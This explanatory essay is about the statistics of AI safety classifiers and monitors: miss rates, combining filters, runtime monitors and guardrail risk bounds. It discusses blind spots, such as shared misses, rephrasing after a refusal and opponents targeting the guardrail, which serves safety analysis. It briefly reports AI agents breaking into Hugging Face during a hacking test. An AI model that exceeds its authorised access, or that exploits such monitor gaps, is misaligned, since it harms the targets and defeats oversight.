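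Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangers, 90% of its warnings come in time, and drivers respond well to 90% of those. The alarm then prevents about 80% of the accidents. Cutting its miss rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this to about 81%, so the builder would do better to work on the timing or the drivers' response.

The classifier must also be running for a bound on its miss rate to limit harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That may well be true, but those safeguards evidently weren't in use during the test, so their miss rate made no difference. Retrospective testing on one known incident is also weak evidence that the safeguards would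 prevent the next one. OpenAI says it has since added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity.

### Two filters

Butler and Finelli's warning about redundant alarms also applies to filters. Two filters that each miss 1% of unsafe requests would together miss only 0.01% if their misses were independent. But if 1% of unsafe requests are in a language that neither filter handles, both may miss exactly those requests, and the pair would still miss 1%. The developer therefore has to test the pair as a single classifier.

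The result also depends on how the developer combines the filters. The table assumes that each filter has a 1% miss rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate.

| The pair flags a request if | Possible miss rate | Miss rate if independent | Possible false alarm rate | False alarm rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either filter flags it | 0% to 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% to 1% | 1.0% |
| both filters flag it | 1% to 2% | 1.99% | 0% to 0.5% | 0.0025% |

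Requiring both flags would help the reviewers most. If errors are independent, reviewers would get about 250 false alarms a day instead of 50,000, and 28% of flags would be right, but there would be one extra miss a day. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, describes a setup like this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, where a fast classifier flags conversations about hacking or biology and a slower model determines whether to block the response. If the slower model checks only what the fast one flags, a miss by either lets the response through.

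*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured how three monitors work together. The monitors check a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, and they reject outputs that fail their checks. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned range. The second checks for unusual brightness, colour saturation and similar image properties. The third compares the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the table gives percentages of all images.

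| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal activity | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

If the monitors' misses were independent, the three together would accept about 10.0% wrong outputs, which is very close to the actual 10.5%. This supports using monitors that check different things. But each monitor alone misses more than three-quarters of the wrong outputs, so a blind spot shared by all three in 1% of cases would barely change the result. The result therefore provides little evidence about two filters that each miss only 1%. The combination also rejects 39% of the network's correct outputs, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

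### Bounding the share of unsafe runs

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, turn a miss rate into a bound on harm for a robot that steers by camera. The robot follows a learned policy while a classifier examines each image. If the danger score reaches the threshold, the robot brakes, and the run ends. A state counts as unsafe if one more action under the policy could leave the robot unable to stop safely. Park and colleagues prove that

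Pr(a run with the alarm ends in harm) ≤ q × m

Here q is the share of runs that reach an unsafe state without the alarm, and m is the miss rate on the first unsafe image of those runs.

The proof compares runs with and without the alarm. A run can end in harm only if the alarm stays silent at the first unsafe state. If the alarm went off earlier, the robot has already stopped. If it didn't, the robot has done what it would have done without an alarm, so it receives the same image. The builder can therefore estimate both q and m from recorded runs without the alarm.

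Park and colleagues calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound for each of the two probabilities, each with a failure probability of at most δ/2. They then choose the highest threshold at which the product of the two bounds is within a limit ξ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of runs that end in harm is at most ξ.

The experiment used AI Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting furniture. The learned policy was safe in only about 30% of runs. To keep harm to 10% of runs, the alarm could miss at most about one unsafe case in seven, so it had to stop at least 60% of all runs. With 20,000 calibration runs and δ at 1%, the method met the target. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did not, and a threshold equal to ξ failed when ξ was 3%. The same method without the confidence margins did about as well, but it has no guarantee. The robot reached its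 goal less often with the alarm, which is unavoidable when the policy is so often unsafe.

In the chatbot example, q is one in 100,000 and m is 1%, so the formula gives one unsafe answer in 10 million requests, or one a day. But the proof doesn't cover users who rephrase a request after a refusal. This problem doesn't arise with the robot, because it stays stopped once it has stopped.

For the robot, the bound still holds only if the brakes always work and conditions don't change. Park and colleagues also leave aside the differences between the simulator and the real world. The proof requires calibration images from the last moment when braking still works, but the description of the data refers to the first unsafe state in each run. If "unsafe" there means that the robot has already hit something, the calibration measures how well the alarm recognises collisions, not how well it prevents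 them.

### Bounding the risk of the final text

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) aim for a similar bound on a language model's final text. A second model, the guardrail, checks the answer after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guardrail rates a claim as too risky, the system deletes it and the language model tries again. If the language model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to the model's stored calculations to push it towards a different answer.

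The risk of an answer is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail gives to "safe". Let R be the average risk of n calibration answers. The upper bound r is the solution above R of

exp(−n h(R, r)) = δ, where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If R is zero, r equals 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the bound for a test without a miss. For 1,000 answers with an average risk of 5%, r is 6.9% at 95% confidence, compared with 8.9% from the simpler form of Hoeffding's inequality. Kang and colleagues also calculate a binomial bound and use the lower of the two.

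The system had the lowest average risk of six methods tested on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to make the language model comply. In another test, every setting tried stayed below a 10% limit. An answer took about seven seconds, or under five when the guardrail stored its earlier calculations. Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds.

They state the bound as if it applied to each answer, but they prove only a bound on the average. An average risk of 7% could mean that seven answers in 100 are certainly unsafe and the rest are harmless.

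The more serious problem is that the same guardrail removes risky claims and measures the remaining risk. If it doesn't flag a recipe for a poison, it lets the recipe through and records a risk near zero. The tests added text designed to defeat the language model, so they don't show what happens when an opponent targets the guardrail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier that defines the risk. A better check would be to have people label a random sample of final answers, as in an ordinary test of a classifier.

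### What a low rate leaves out

Dobbe raises a more general objection to safety arguments based on probabilities. In Leveson's words, "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A robot too slow and light to hurt anyone is safe even with an unreliable alarm, while a reliable alarm may be useless if its task leaves out the danger that matters.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a truck's trailer that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. They also found that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A miss rate for the dangers the system was meant to detect would have covered neither the truck nor the driver's inattention, which may get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

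Leveson distinguishes four kinds of control error: an unsafe action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. A miss rate counts only missing actions. System-safety engineers therefore begin with the states a system must never enter and look for constraints that prevent those states. For Autopilot, Dobbe suggests either making sure it can detect predictable scenes, such as a crossing truck, or restricting it to situations where its errors can't lead to danger. Dobbe also argues that engineers should expect the model to fail and examine the measures that take over when it does.

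Defenders of probabilistic guarantees can reply that others can check a stated rate. Suppose a manufacturer claims that drivers face at most one danger without a warning per 100,000 hours. If a fleet then has ten in 300,000 hours, the claim is almost certainly false, since a true rate at the limit would produce ten or more only about 0.1% of the time. A list of hazards has no comparable test, because engineers who forgot a hazard, such as the crossing truck, won't find it by rereading their list.

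A rate can also include design flaws and interactions if it covers the whole system. He and colleagues define residual risk to include every failure, whatever its cause. But a simulator reproduces only the interactions that someone built into it, and an inattentive driver is hard to simulate. Leveson and Dobbe are right that a classifier's miss rate does not measure safety. Their argument is much weaker against a rate of harm measured for the whole system in real use, but someone must still analyse the hazards to decide what counts as harm.

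### What developers publish and regulators ask

Outsiders can check a rate only if the developer publishes it with enough detail. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards work or to compare them. It asks developers to report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with false alarm rates on harmless prompts.

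The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* covers three models and puts them all in the company's "High" capability category for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. To check such a conclusion for a classifier, a reader needs the miss rate, the source of the test cases and the number of unsafe ones. The number matters because one miss in 100 unsafe cases and 100 misses in 10,000 both give a miss rate of 1%, but the upper bounds on the true miss rate at 95% confidence are 4.7% and 1.2%.

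Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the miss rate. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify text according to written policies. In one internal test, a model's answer for a text counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all the policies. The test is strict, but it combines misses with false alarms, so the result doesn't show how often the model misses a violation.

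EASA, the European aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. According to Dario and colleagues, the guidance recommends training data that represent a learned component's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the component is designed to work. It also stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. Both measures address an assumption behind every bound on the miss rate, that the cases met in use resemble the test cases.

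The conditions that define a domain are hard to meet. In Dario and colleagues' domain for runway detection, the aircraft had to be within a certain range of positions and angles, in clear daylight without fog or rain. Only 64% of the images in a public training set were within the range of positions and angles. The data did not record the weather, so the monitor that checked the domain could not detect fog. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to the test images, the network was wrong on 29% of them. Another monitor, which checked image properties, stopped nearly all of these errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all the images.
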